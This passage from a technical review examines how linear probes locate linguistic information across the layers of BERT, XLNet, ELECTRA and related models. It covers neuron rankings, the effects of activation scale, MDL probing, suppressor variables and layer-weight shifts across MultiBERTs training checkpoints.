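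Durrani and colleagues built their layer profiles by counting how many top-ranked neurons each layer contributes. This count can differ widely from a layer's share of the total weight. If one layer has 768 neurons with a weight of 0.1 each, and another has 50 neurons with a weight of 1 and the rest at zero, the first layer holds 61% of the total weight, but all of the top 50 neurons are in the second. The profiles are evidence of where the largest weights are, and any claim about the whole weight distribution is an inference from them.

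Which neurons rank highest also depends on the ranking method. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared six methods on single layers. The elastic-net ranking had an average overlap of 0.26 with the others (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set), which means about 20 shared neurons between two sets of 50. A pure L2 penalty scored 0.18 and random selection 0.02. The distribution of top neurons across layers may depend less on the method. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) grouped neurons with highly correlated activations in BERT and XLNet, and about 95% of the groups stayed within one layer or its close neighbours. A method that selects a near-copy of a neuron will therefore usually select one from the same region of the model.

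### How many neurons are enough

To find a minimal set of neurons, Durrani and colleagues retrained the probe on the top 1%, then the top 2%, and so on, until its accuracy came within half a point of that of the probe on all neurons. The table gives the set's size and its share of the model's neurons.

| Task | BERT | XLNet | T-ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 430 (6%) | 368 (12%) |
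| Semantic tags | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 716 (10%) | 307 (10%) |
| Chunking | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 860 (12%) | 983 (32%) |
| CCG supertags | 1,500 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) | 2,365 (33%) | 1,014 (33%) |

In each task, BERT and XLNet need the same number of neurons, measured in coarse steps of 1% (about 100 neurons). A looser tolerance of two points also gave similar sizes in three of the tasks, for example 698 neurons for BERT and 734 for XLNet in supertagging. XLNet is therefore more concentrated because of where these neurons are, not because it needs fewer of them.

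Durrani and colleagues tested the ranking with an ablation. They kept 20% of the neurons, set the rest to zero in the test data, and measured the probe's accuracy without retraining it.

| Task and model | All | Top 20% | Random 20% | Bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, BERT | 96.0 | 90.2 | 28.5 | 16.9 |
| Part of speech, XLNet | 96.1 | 92.3 | 58.2 | 44.6 |
| Semantic tags, BERT | 92.1 | 84.3 | 64.3 | 59.0 |
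| Semantic tags, XLNet | 92.6 | 90.7 | 72.1 | 25.4 |
| Chunking, BERT | 95.0 | 89.0 | 75.8 | 66.8 |
| Chunking, XLNet | 94.2 | 89.2 | 75.3 | 46.7 |
| CCG supertags, BERT | 92.2 | 75.1 | 71.1 | 59.1 |
| CCG supertags, XLNet | 92.6 | 76.5 | 63.7 | 62.4 |

The top-ranked neurons always outperform a random choice, so the ranking does find the weights that the probe depends on. For supertagging on BERT, the margin is only four points. Durrani and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the task, which spreads the information over more neurons. The much weaker penalty may also have contributed, because it lets the probe put small weights on thousands of neurons.

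Zeroing neurons shows which ones an existing probe relies on, but not where the information is, because a new probe might do well with other neurons. Durrani and colleagues (2023) tested this by retraining probes on subsets of neurons. With 5% of BERT's neurons, a part-of-speech probe scored 95.9% on the top neurons, 94.1% on random ones and 93.2% on the bottom ones. For XLNet, the figures were 96.5%, 95.2% and 91.2%. Across three tasks and three models, probes on random neurons always scored within three points of probes on the top ones. A random 5% comes from all layers in roughly equal numbers, so a probe with weights spread evenly across layers could do nearly as well on XLNet as the concentrated probe that training produced.

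Durrani and colleagues also ran Hewitt and Liang's control task, which uses random labels. For part-of-speech tagging on BERT, real accuracy exceeded control accuracy by 14.5 points with all neurons and by 31.7 points with the 400 selected ones. In supertagging, the margin grew from 7.3 to 15.1 points for BERT and from 14.0 to 24.2 for XLNet. A smaller probe can memorise less (it has 17,600 weights instead of 439,000 for part-of-speech tagging), so much of the improvement would probably appear with any 400 neurons. The control tasks are therefore better evidence for using small probes than for this particular ranking of neurons.

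The neurons a probe uses also differ from those the language model uses. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, studied single layers of mBERT and found that they could set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero without changing the model's predictions. Their simplest ranking compares each neuron's average activations between labels and trains no probe. It was usually better than ranking by linear-probe weights at finding neurons that, when modified, changed a word's tense, number or gender in the output.

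### Which layers the top neurons come from

For part-of-speech tagging, every BERT layer contributed to the top neurons, while lower layers contributed the most in XLNet and T-ELMo. XLNet's embedding layer contributed none. All three ELMo layers contributed, but this is weak evidence of spread in so shallow a model. Results for semantic tagging were similar. All BERT layers contributed, layers 4 to 7 the most, whereas in XLNet, T-ELMo and ELMo the first layer after the embedding contributed the most.

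In the syntactic tasks, the neurons came from higher layers. BERT's chunking neurons were mostly in its middle and higher layers. In supertagging, the other models' top neurons shifted to the final layers. BERT's still came from across the network, but the final layers contributed the most. Neurons from XLNet's embedding layer were rare in every task.

The rise from word-level tasks to syntax fits the order that Tenney and colleagues found with mixing weights. But the penalty also changed between these tasks, so either the task or the penalty could have caused the shift in the profile. Comparing models on a fixed task is cleaner.

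Durrani and colleagues drew the profiles as bar charts and did not compute their entropy. The charts in the 2023 paper still allow a rough estimate, because the highest mark on each vertical axis is close to the height of the tallest bar. The table lists these marks for BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, a 2019 model that has BERT's architecture and is also trained to fill in masked tokens.

| Task (neurons selected) | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
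|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (about 500) | 80 | 140 | 200 |
| Semantic tags (about 500) | 60 | 70 | 160 |
| CCG supertags (about 1,500) | 175 | 200 | 500 |

For part-of-speech tagging, the layer with the most top neurons holds roughly 16% of them in BERT and roughly 40% in XLNet, compared with 7.7% per layer if they were spread evenly. The effective number of layers is at least one divided by the largest share, so by neuron count it is at least six for BERT. For XLNet it is at most about eight, even if all its other layers except the embedding contribute equally. XLNet's top neurons are much more concentrated than BERT's, but they are far from all being in one layer.

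In the 2020 paper by Dalvi and colleagues, which used one fixed penalty throughout, probes on single layers came within 1% of the accuracy of a probe on all layers together for up to 11 BERT layers and up to 10 XLNet layers on these word-labelling tasks. When layers were concatenated in order, starting from the embedding, the probe needed on average 5.3 layers in BERT to come that close, and 2.5 in XLNet. XLNet makes the information available earlier, which matches the position of its top neurons for the word-level tasks. Its later layers mostly keep that information, but the probe over all neurons still gives them few of its largest weights.

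### Spread across layers and spread across labels

Durrani and colleagues call BERT "distributed" and XLNet "localized" in two senses. One concerns layers, as described above, and the other concerns how many labels share a neuron. Both models need 400 neurons for part-of-speech tagging, but far fewer are selected for each label in XLNet, so the sets for different labels must overlap less.

About 400 neurons for 44 labels could mean that each label has nine neurons of its own (396 in total) or that each label has 45 neurons and every neuron serves five labels (also 396). XLNet is closer to the first arrangement and BERT to the second. Neither arrangement determines which layers the neurons are in, since a label's nine neurons could all be in layer 1 or in nine different layers.

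The number and location of neurons also vary by label. Interjections and the English particle *to* needed few neurons in all four models, and plural proper names needed many. The neurons for foreign words were mostly in the final layers of every model, and those for adjectives were in the lowest layers. A task's profile combines the profiles of its labels. The ranking counts all labels equally, so rare labels such as foreign words affect the task's profile more than they would if labels were weighted by frequency.

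### Is the training objective the cause?

BERT-base and XLNet-base have the same number of layers and neurons, and their probes had the same penalties in most tasks, but the models were trained differently. BERT learned to fill in masked tokens and to judge whether one sentence follows another. XLNet learned to predict tokens one at a time in random orders, using the tokens already revealed. ELMo and T-ELMo also predict words one at a time, and T-ELMo's top neurons cluster in a few layers, as XLNet's do. These comparisons suggest, but do not prove, that predicting tokens in sequence concentrates probe weights and filling in masks spreads them.

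BERT and XLNet differ in more than their training objective, so comparing them can't show that the objective caused the gap. XLNet borrows its position encoding and its memory of preceding text from an earlier model, Transformer-XL, and it splits words into pieces with a different vocabulary. Its publicly released versions also learned from more text than BERT. XLNet is an imperfect stand-in for current models that read from left to right, because its random prediction order gives it context from both sides of a word. The 2020 study also has only one model of this size for each objective. A second BERT, trained from a different random start, might have a different profile, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to chance.

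RoBERTa gives a partial test of whether the training objective explains the difference, since it shares BERT's masked objective but drops the sentence-pair task. In the largest contribution from any single layer, it resembles BERT in semantic tagging and supertagging and falls between BERT and XLNet in part-of-speech tagging, which is some evidence for the objective's role. But its neurons are located more like XLNet's, with few in the embedding layer and most of those for syntactic tasks in the final layer.

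The French results in the 2023 paper are harder to reconcile with the explanation. Durrani and colleagues probed three masked models for parts of speech on the same French data. The charts' axes run to 60 for mBERT, 80 for XLM-RoBERTa and 160 for FlauBERT, which was trained only on French. The tallest bars therefore differ by a factor of more than two, about as much as BERT's and XLNet's do in English, even though all three models learned to fill in masks. Whatever causes this difference between models with the same objective could also cause the difference in English.

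The 2023 paper repeated the analysis after fine-tuning BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on sentence-level tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The top neurons moved towards lower layers in RoBERTa and XLNet but hardly moved in BERT. After fine-tuning on the sentiment task, a part-of-speech probe retrained on the bottom 5% of neurons reached 93.4% in BERT, 60.4% in RoBERTa and 35.2% in XLNet, compared with over 91% in all three before fine-tuning. RoBERTa lost much of the redundancy that BERT kept, even though both have masked objectives and were fine-tuned on the same task.

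Using the same penalty strengths for both models does not establish that their layers encode information differently, either. As the two-layer example showed, a penalty favours the layer with the larger scale. If activations grow or shrink more from layer to layer in XLNet than in BERT, the same $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ would concentrate XLNet's weights even if the two models' layers encoded the same information. The same possibility applies to a later comparison of both models with ELECTRA.

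## Layers of different scale: when a large weight does not mean more information

In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) ran 500 tokens through the 12-layer versions of BERT and XLNet and measured the norm (vector length) of each hidden state. The norm stayed roughly the same across BERT's layers but varied widely across XLNet's, where the embedding's norm was tiny compared with that of every other layer. A probe multiplies its weights by these activations, so a layer's weight depends on the size of its activations as well as on what they encode.

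### How a small layer gets a large weight

A classifier might use a weighted average of two layers, an embedding with norm 1 and a later layer with norm 10, and work best when both contribute equally to the averaged vector. The mixing weights would then have to be in the ratio 10 to 1, which gives the embedding 91% of the weight. Someone who used the weights to locate the property would choose the embedding, although half of the mixture comes from the later layer.

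In 2020, Toshniwal and colleagues probed XLNet for coreference with mixing weights and concluded that the model relies heavily on its embedding layer. Fayyaz and colleagues think the layer's large weight only makes up for its small norm.

A layer close to zero can also collect weight while contributing almost nothing. If $h_0 \approx 0$, the mixture is

$$h \approx \gamma\,(1-s_0)\sum_{\ell \ge 1} \frac{s_\ell}{1-s_0}\,h_\ell$$

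so $s_0$ only rescales the average of the other layers, which $\gamma$ already does. A weight of 0.1 on the embedding with $\gamma = 1$ gives the same vector as a weight of 0.55 with $\gamma = 2$. The data cannot distinguish the two.

In a concatenated probe, scale has the opposite effect, because the penalty pushes weight away from the smaller layer. This would explain why Durrani and colleagues found almost no top neurons in XLNet's embedding layer. If so, the embedding layer's tiny norm gave it a large share of the weight in one kind of probe and almost none in the other, though this is an inference across different tasks and probe designs.

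One remedy is to normalise the hidden states before mixing them. Fayyaz and colleagues did this in an appendix, but dropped mixing weights for their main comparison.

### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes using minimum description length (MDL) instead. Suppose Alice has hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, sending a label with $K$ possible values takes $\log_2 K$ bits. If both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability of $p$, sending the label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is the probe's cross-entropy loss on that example.

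Bob does not start with the probe, so the total has to include the cost of getting it to him. In the online version of the code, Alice sends a small first block of labels without a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next, larger block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until all the labels have arrived. The total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

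where $t_i$ is the number of labels that Bob has after block $i$, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 words and four possible tags, so that each label costs 2 bits without a probe.

| Block | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 labels, no probe | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| Next 300, probe trained on 100 | 150 bits (0.5 each) | 360 bits (1.2 each) |
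| Last 600, probe trained on 400 | 120 bits (0.2 each) | 240 bits (0.4 each) |
| Total | 470 bits | 800 bits |
| Compression (2,000 bits divided by total) | 4.3 | 2.5 |

Probes trained on all 1,000 examples might reach the same accuracy on both layers, but layer A still has the shorter code because a probe needs fewer examples to learn the tags from it. Voita and Titov also describe a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. The two codes agreed in their experiments.

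Their results for part-of-speech tagging on ELMo show why the distinction matters. Accuracy was 97.5% on layer 1 and 97.3% on layer 2, but the online code needed 96,000 bits for layer 1 and 115,000 for layer 2. Assigning random labels to each word lowered layer 1 accuracy by only 5.6 points, to 91.9%, but made the code more than five times as long. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

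MDL probing trains a separate probe on each layer, so differences in norm between layers cannot shift weight from one to another. Like the accuracy of a single-layer probe, the result measures how informative each layer is, but it does not give each layer's share of the weight.

### Where BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA hold linguistic information

ELECTRA builds on BERT's design but has a different training objective. A generator fills in masked tokens, and the main network learns to detect which tokens the generator has replaced. Fayyaz and colleagues measured compression on each layer of the three models for five of the tasks that Tenney and colleagues used. Their probes reduce each hidden state to 256 numbers and pool the results with attention, so they are not strictly linear.

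ELECTRA's peak compression was the highest in all five tasks, although for entities it led BERT by only 16.88 to 16.87. The table shows the layer where each model's compression peaks, from 0 (the embedding) to 12, with the centre of gravity of compression in brackets. The centre was calculated here from the published layer scores, and would be 6.0 if compression were equal in every layer.

| Task | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
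|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 8 (6.5) | 6 (6.1) | 8 (6.7) |
| Entities | 9 (6.5) | 4 (6.0) | 6 (6.4) |
| Semantic roles | 7 (6.3) | 4 (6.0) | 7 (6.4) |
| Coreference | 9 (6.5) | 9 (6.1) | 10 (6.8) |
| Relations | 9 (6.6) | 10 (6.4) | 8 (6.7) |

Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that XLNet concentrates linguistic knowledge in earlier layers than BERT, and ELECTRA in deeper ones. XLNet's centre is earlier than BERT's in every task, but only by 0.2 to 0.5 of a layer. The evidence for ELECTRA is weak. Its centre is at most 0.3 of a layer deeper than BERT's, and for entities it is earlier.

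The models differ more in how much of their peak compression remains in the final layer. For dependencies, the figure is 84% in ELECTRA, 73% in BERT and 51% in XLNet.

Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the training objective causes these differences. BERT and XLNet must recover specific tokens at the last layer, a surface task that may push out grammatical information, whereas ELECTRA's task of detecting replaced tokens requires more awareness of context. This fits ELECTRA's higher compression in the last layers, but it doesn't explain why XLNet loses so much more than BERT, since both have to recover tokens. XLNet also differs from BERT in architecture, and the comparison includes only one model per objective.

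In the same study, Fayyaz and colleagues ran a cleaner test, though for another purpose. They fine-tuned all three models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which changes the task but keeps the architecture and starting weights fixed. Dependency compression in the last layer fell by 12% in both BERT and ELECTRA, and by 58% in XLNet. In layer 1 it fell by 10% in XLNet and by less in the others. The training task therefore affects what a model's last layers retain, but the size of the effect depends on the model. Fine-tuning is also short, and a model trained from scratch on another objective might differ in all its layers.

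### Activations in the thousands

Newer models still have differences in scale between layers. In most current transformers, each layer normalises its input. As *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains, the layer's computation then depends far more on the direction of the hidden state than on its size, so a single number can grow very large without much effect on the next layer. The norm of the whole hidden state also grows, and *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) links this growth to an imbalance in influence between layers at different depths.

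This growth may do little harm to a probe that reads one layer, because the probe can scale its weights to match. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) tested this on the smallest GPT-2 with probes that recover the grammatical links between words. The best layer scored 0.7755 with raw hidden states and 0.7741 with normalised ones. The scores differed by more than 0.015 only in the deepest layers, where the norms grow sharply.

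A few extreme values in otherwise ordinary vectors cause much more trouble. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) compared two versions of Qwen-1B, one with a learned gate that scales down parts of the attention output. The ungated version has massive activations, single numbers far larger than the rest of the hidden state. The largest measured was 17,536, in the first token's hidden state at layer 8, compared with a maximum of 378 in the gated version.

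Kim and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer of the gated and ungated models to predict the next token. After one pass through the data on raw hidden states, the ungated model's probes did much worse than the gated model's in layers 8 to 28. In those layers they also did worse than a probe with all-zero weights, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

This is probably because a learning rate that suits the other dimensions is far too high for one with very large activations. If an activation is 10,000, increasing its weight by 0.001 raises a token's score by 10, which multiplies the token's odds by about 22,000.

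Kim and colleagues then standardised each dimension, which does not change the set of functions a linear probe can represent. Most of the gap disappeared under the same training budget. A smaller gap remained in layers 8 to 17, but it disappeared when they left out the first token. With a lower learning rate and up to five passes, the two models reached comparable loss at every depth. The raw curves would have wrongly suggested that next-token information disappears in the middle of the network.

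The remaining gap also shows a limit of standardising. If one token in a sequence of 128 has an extreme value in some dimension and the other 127 are near zero, standardising puts the extreme token $\sqrt{127} \approx 11.3$ standard deviations from the mean and shrinks the differences among the others to almost nothing. It is therefore better to leave out the first token before computing the mean and standard deviation.

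MDL probing is vulnerable to the same problem. The online code adds up the cross-entropy of probes trained on small amounts of data, so a layer with massive activations could get a long code even if its information is easy to read after the activations are rescaled.

### Weights that cancel noise

Standardising does not turn weights into a measure of information, because a probe can need a feature that is unrelated to the label. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured how much weights and information can differ. They took hidden states from the step-by-step reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and copied each into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled a state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. They trained 150 linear probes to predict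 this label, one for each of 25 tasks at three layers of each model, using standardised hidden states and an L2 penalty.

For every probe, they compared the weight vector, the activation pattern (the vector of covariances between each dimension and the probe's score), and the class-mean difference (the average recovering state minus the average failed state).

The pattern and the class-mean difference were almost the same vector, with a median cosine of 0.99. The weight vector's median cosine with the pattern was only 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. The weights were also less stable than the patterns. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe on five different subsets of the questions and compared the two least similar results. The median cosine between those two was 0.82 for Llama's weights and 0.84 for Qwen's, compared with 0.99 for the patterns.

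The explanation comes from brain imaging, where researchers had been reading classifier weights as maps of brain activity. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two measurement channels. The average of channel 1 is 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while channel 2 has an average of zero in both. The noise in the two channels is correlated, with the covariance matrix

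$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}$$

The best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, even though channel 2 contains no signal. Channel 2 is useful because it is correlated with the noise in channel 1, so adding it cancels some of that noise. The correlation with the label is 0.83 for channel 1 alone, 0.04 for channel 2 alone, and 0.92 for the weighted sum.

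Multiplying the data's covariance matrix by the weights gives the pattern. Its entry for channel 2 is $-0.30 \times 1 + 0.15 \times 2 = 0$, which correctly shows that the channel has no signal.

A feature like channel 2 is called a suppressor variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example in which a blood marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women. A model that also knows the patient's sex can subtract the right baseline and diagnose better, even if the disease is equally common in both sexes. A doctor who saw the large weight on sex might wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk.

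Regularisation does not solve this. Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 channels with a known signal. The correlation between the logistic regression weights and the true signal pattern was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. For the activation patterns, it was between 0.96 and 0.99 in every case. Sparse weights, like those Durrani and colleagues obtained with the elastic net, can therefore include suppressors too.

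Noise cancelling is probably not the only reason for the low cosines on Llama and Qwen. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained on standardised states but compared the vectors in the original units. In those units, a larger standard deviation makes a dimension's weight smaller and its pattern entry larger. For example, two uncorrelated dimensions with standard deviations of 1 and 3 and equal standardised weights have a weight vector of $(1, 1/3)$ and a pattern of $(1, 3)$. The cosine between them is 0.6, although neither dimension cancels any noise.

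Each of these probes reads one layer, so the result concerns dimensions within a layer. Applying it to layer shares is a plausible inference, because a concatenated probe can cancel noise common to neighbouring layers, as in the earlier example with $h_2 - h_1$.

For ordinary least-squares probes, Haufe and colleagues prove that the pattern is proportional to each feature's covariance with the label, which can be computed without a probe. The pattern therefore misses information that only a combination of features provides. In a residual stream, it should also look more spread out across layers than the weights, because a signal that persists through twenty layers covaries with the score in all of them.

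### Making layer shares comparable

The two-channel example can also be read as a model with two layers and one number in each. The layer without a signal has 67% of the total absolute weight. Standardising each layer first multiplies each weight by its layer's standard deviation, which lowers that share to 30%.

A further improvement is to measure what each layer contributes to the probe's score $z = \sum_k w_k \cdot h_k$:

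$$q_\ell = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_\ell \cdot h_\ell,\; z)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)}$$

These shares always sum to 1. In the example, they are 100% for the layer with the signal and 0% for the other. For mixing weights, $\gamma s_\ell\, v \cdot h_\ell$ replaces $w_\ell \cdot h_\ell$. A layer's share can be negative, and the entropy formula then no longer applies. In that case, the standard deviation of each layer's contribution is a safer basis for counting effective layers. With either version, how the weight divides between redundant layers still depends on the penalty.

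Repeating the training shows how much of a profile is due to chance, but changing the random seed is not always enough. A linear probe with an L2 penalty has a single best solution, so every seed gives the same weights if training runs to the end. For these probes the data have to change, as they did in the five subsets of Mehrafarin and Konstas. Seeds matter more for mixing weights, because the probe multiplies them by the classifier's weights, which makes the training problem non-convex. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained probes with mixing weights to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B had answered correctly, and compared the layer weights across seeds and languages. They mixed raw hidden states, so differences in norm could affect the weights, but their ablations pointed to the same middle layers.

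Ablation removes a layer and measures the loss in accuracy. Wilming and colleagues describe a related method that shuffles one feature's values across examples and leaves the other features unchanged. Suppressors look important under both methods, since removing channel 2 in the example lowers the correlation with the label from 0.92 to 0.83. Interpreting an ablation therefore also requires a probe trained on the layer alone. If that probe scores at chance but removing the layer lowers accuracy, the layer is cancelling noise. If that probe scores well and a probe retrained without the layer loses no accuracy, other layers supply the same information, however large the layer's share of the weight was.

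## How layer weights change while a model is being trained

Most studies of layer weights probe a finished model, where the effects of training objective, architecture, data and training length are mixed. Researchers can isolate the effect of training length by probing checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points during training.

In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained RoBERTa from scratch, saved about 62 checkpoints, and fitted linear classifiers to a learned weighted sum of all the layers. They could have compared the layer weights across checkpoints, but analysed only the probes' scores, because they wanted to know when a model acquires different kinds of knowledge. On linguistic tasks, 97% of the improvement came within the first 20% of training. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) tracked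 the weights as well as the scores.

### Five BERTs with 58 checkpoints each

The models come from MultiBERTs, a public set of reproductions of the 12-layer BERT-base. Each run used the same training objective as the original BERT but lasted 2 million steps, twice as many. The five runs in the study differ in their random starting weights.

The earliest trained checkpoint in the public set is from step 20,000, when probes for many tasks had almost reached their final scores. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues therefore retrained all five models from their original starting weights on similar text. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps up to step 1,000 and then every 1,000 steps up to step 20,000, which gave 29 early checkpoints per run. With the 29 public checkpoints per run, they had 290 checkpoints, and they trained a probe on each one for each of nine tasks, making 2,610 probes.

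| Task | Label on each token | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | One of 51 tags | 115,812 |
| Entities | One of 18 entity types, or none | 115,812 |
| Coreference | Whether the token is part of a coreferring expression | A subset of the same sentences |
| Dependencies | Relation to the word it depends on (36 types) | 12,543 |
| Semantic tags | One of 69 tags | 7,745 |
| Topic | Which of 20 mailing lists the text comes from | 9,051 |
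| Sentiment | Whether a film review is positive | 67,349 |
| Question answering | Whether the token is part of the answer | 87,599 |
| Inference | Whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | 550,152 |

The probe averages the embedding and the 12 layers using learned layer weights and feeds the result to a single linear layer, so it is closer to a true linear probe than Tenney and colleagues' probe. Its training loss is the length of Voita and Titov's variational code, which is the cross-entropy plus the description length of the classifier. The description length term pushes the classifier to ignore some of the 768 numbers in the averaged vector, but it does not apply to the layer weights. If those weights concentrate on a few layers, a penalty is therefore not the direct cause, though it could be in the elastic-net probes of Durrani and colleagues.

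At every checkpoint, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues recorded the layer weights, the code length, and the macro-F1, a score that counts every label equally. They also compared successive probes by the angle between the subspaces their classifiers use.

### Profiles at the start and end of training

At the first checkpoints, the probes for dependencies, semantic tags and entities weighted both the early and the late layers heavily. The sentiment and inference probes relied almost entirely on the last layer, while the coreference and question-answering probes spread their weight over all layers.

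These differences appear before the model has learned much, so they must come largely from the tasks and the architecture. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues explain that a probe on an untrained model can either memorise the embedding's fixed vector for each word or use the random but consistent mixing in later layers. Memorising works fairly well for parts of speech, where probes on the untrained models scored above 60%.

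In the sentiment task, every token in a review carries the review's label, so the vector for "the" is useless until attention has mixed in information from other words. Each randomly initialized layer mixes in more of it, which probably explains why the probe puts the most weight on the last layer. If so, some of the sharpest profiles in the study give no information about what a model learns in training.

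Later in training, the weights specialised by task but did not concentrate on a single layer. The part-of-speech probe used the widest range of layers. The probes for dependencies, semantic tags, entities and coreference also drew on many layers.

The heat maps also show changes in spread that the centre of gravity does not capture. For example, a dependency profile can change from two-ended to flat during training while its centre stays the same.

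Probes for different tasks also train for very different numbers of steps, which makes it hard to compare how sharp their profiles are. With batches of 64 examples, one pass through the data takes about 8,600 steps for inference but only about 120 for semantic tags. As in the probes of Acs and colleagues, Adam only slowly changes the parameters that determine the layer weights, so the inference probe can put nearly all its weight on one layer within a single pass, while the semantic-tag probe would need many passes. Training length doesn't fully explain the differences in sharpness, because the question-answering probe takes about 1,400 steps per pass, more than the sentiment probe, and its early weights were still spread out. Comparing checkpoints on the same task mostly avoids the problem because the dataset is the same.

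### When the centre of gravity moves

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues plotted the centres of gravity as curves, without a table of values, but their text gives the training steps at which the curves change direction. The table here lists those steps alongside the probes' scores.

| Training step | Centre of gravity | Probe scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Depends on how much context the task needs | Already above 60% for parts of speech and coreference |
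| 100 to 1,000 | Drops into the lower half of the model for every task | Little change |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Climbs through the model | Steep rise; parts of speech and topic pass 90% of their final score |
| 10,000 to 500,000 | Tasks separate and settle | Dependencies and coreference converge at about 100,000; entities, sentiment and inference improve after that |
| 500,000 to 2,000,000 | Mostly stable | Slow gains |

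Once the pattern settles, the probes for syntax and simpler semantic tasks have their centres towards the middle layers. The topic probe's centre is lower, and those for sentiment and inference are higher. The centre for question answering also moved up, though less. That probe scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so its layer weights are weak evidence about where the model holds the relevant information.

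The climb ends after 0.5% of training, but the tasks take up to 25% of training to settle at different depths. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that tasks share layers for much of training before they specialise, and that the pipeline order Tenney and colleagues found in fully trained BERT models emerges quite late.

The part-of-speech probe's score had nearly converged by step 10,000, while the layer weights were still shifting between tasks. This fits the earlier evidence that accuracy only loosely constrains the weights. The code length for parts of speech also kept falling after step 10,000, so the information was still becoming easier to extract.

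For sentiment and inference, the scores improved and the code length fell around the time that the weights moved to higher layers. The informativeness explanation predicts this if the higher layers became more useful for these tasks. The study does not include single-layer probes at the same checkpoints, which would be needed to test whether they did, so the step from weights to informativeness is again an inference.

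BERT's learning rate schedule may also affect the timing. The rate rises over the first 10,000 steps and then decays, and the centre stops climbing at about step 10,000. A run with a shorter warm-up might reach the same profile sooner, so the step numbers in the table may not apply to other training recipes.

### Agreement between random starts

The centre of gravity varied little between the five runs, although the subspaces the probes read were more than 80° apart. Such large angles are unsurprising, because models with different random starts need not use the same directions for the same property, and two random directions in 768 dimensions are typically about 88° apart. The centre of gravity depends only on depth, so it can be similar across runs even when the directions differ.

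This reduces, but doesn't remove, the worry that a comparison of BERT with XLNet relies on a single BERT run whose profile is unusual by chance. A nearly flat profile has its centre close to layer 6 in every run, so agreement between runs on a centre near the middle of the model is weak evidence that their profiles match. Agreement on topic, sentiment and inference is stronger evidence because their centres are further from the middle. Durrani and colleagues also ranked individual neurons with a different probe, and the same five runs could vary more under that method.

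### One objective, many profiles

All 290 models had the same training objective, but their layer-weight profiles differed between tasks at the same checkpoint and between checkpoints for the same task. The objective alone therefore cannot determine the profile, and a statement such as "masked models spread their probe weights" needs to specify the task and the stage of training.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used only one training objective, with one architecture at one size, so the objective could still matter. They caution that their study is correlational and that larger next-token models need their own tests, although they expect similar dynamics there.

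The closest test so far is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which applied the same probe to Pythia, a family of next-token models with public checkpoints. It covered seven tasks, five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ten random starts per size. Scores and code lengths improved mostly between steps 1,000 and 10,000, as they had in BERT. The timing matches only when measured in steps, because by step 10,000 the BERT runs had read about 133 million tokens and the Pythia runs about 20 billion. The Pythia probes also learned layer weights, but the paper analyses only F1, code length and subspace angles, so its results cannot show whether the centre of gravity moves in the same way under next-token prediction.

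### How informativeness shifts in next-token models

Several studies have trained single-layer probes on checkpoints of next-token models, so their results concern informativeness and not weights.

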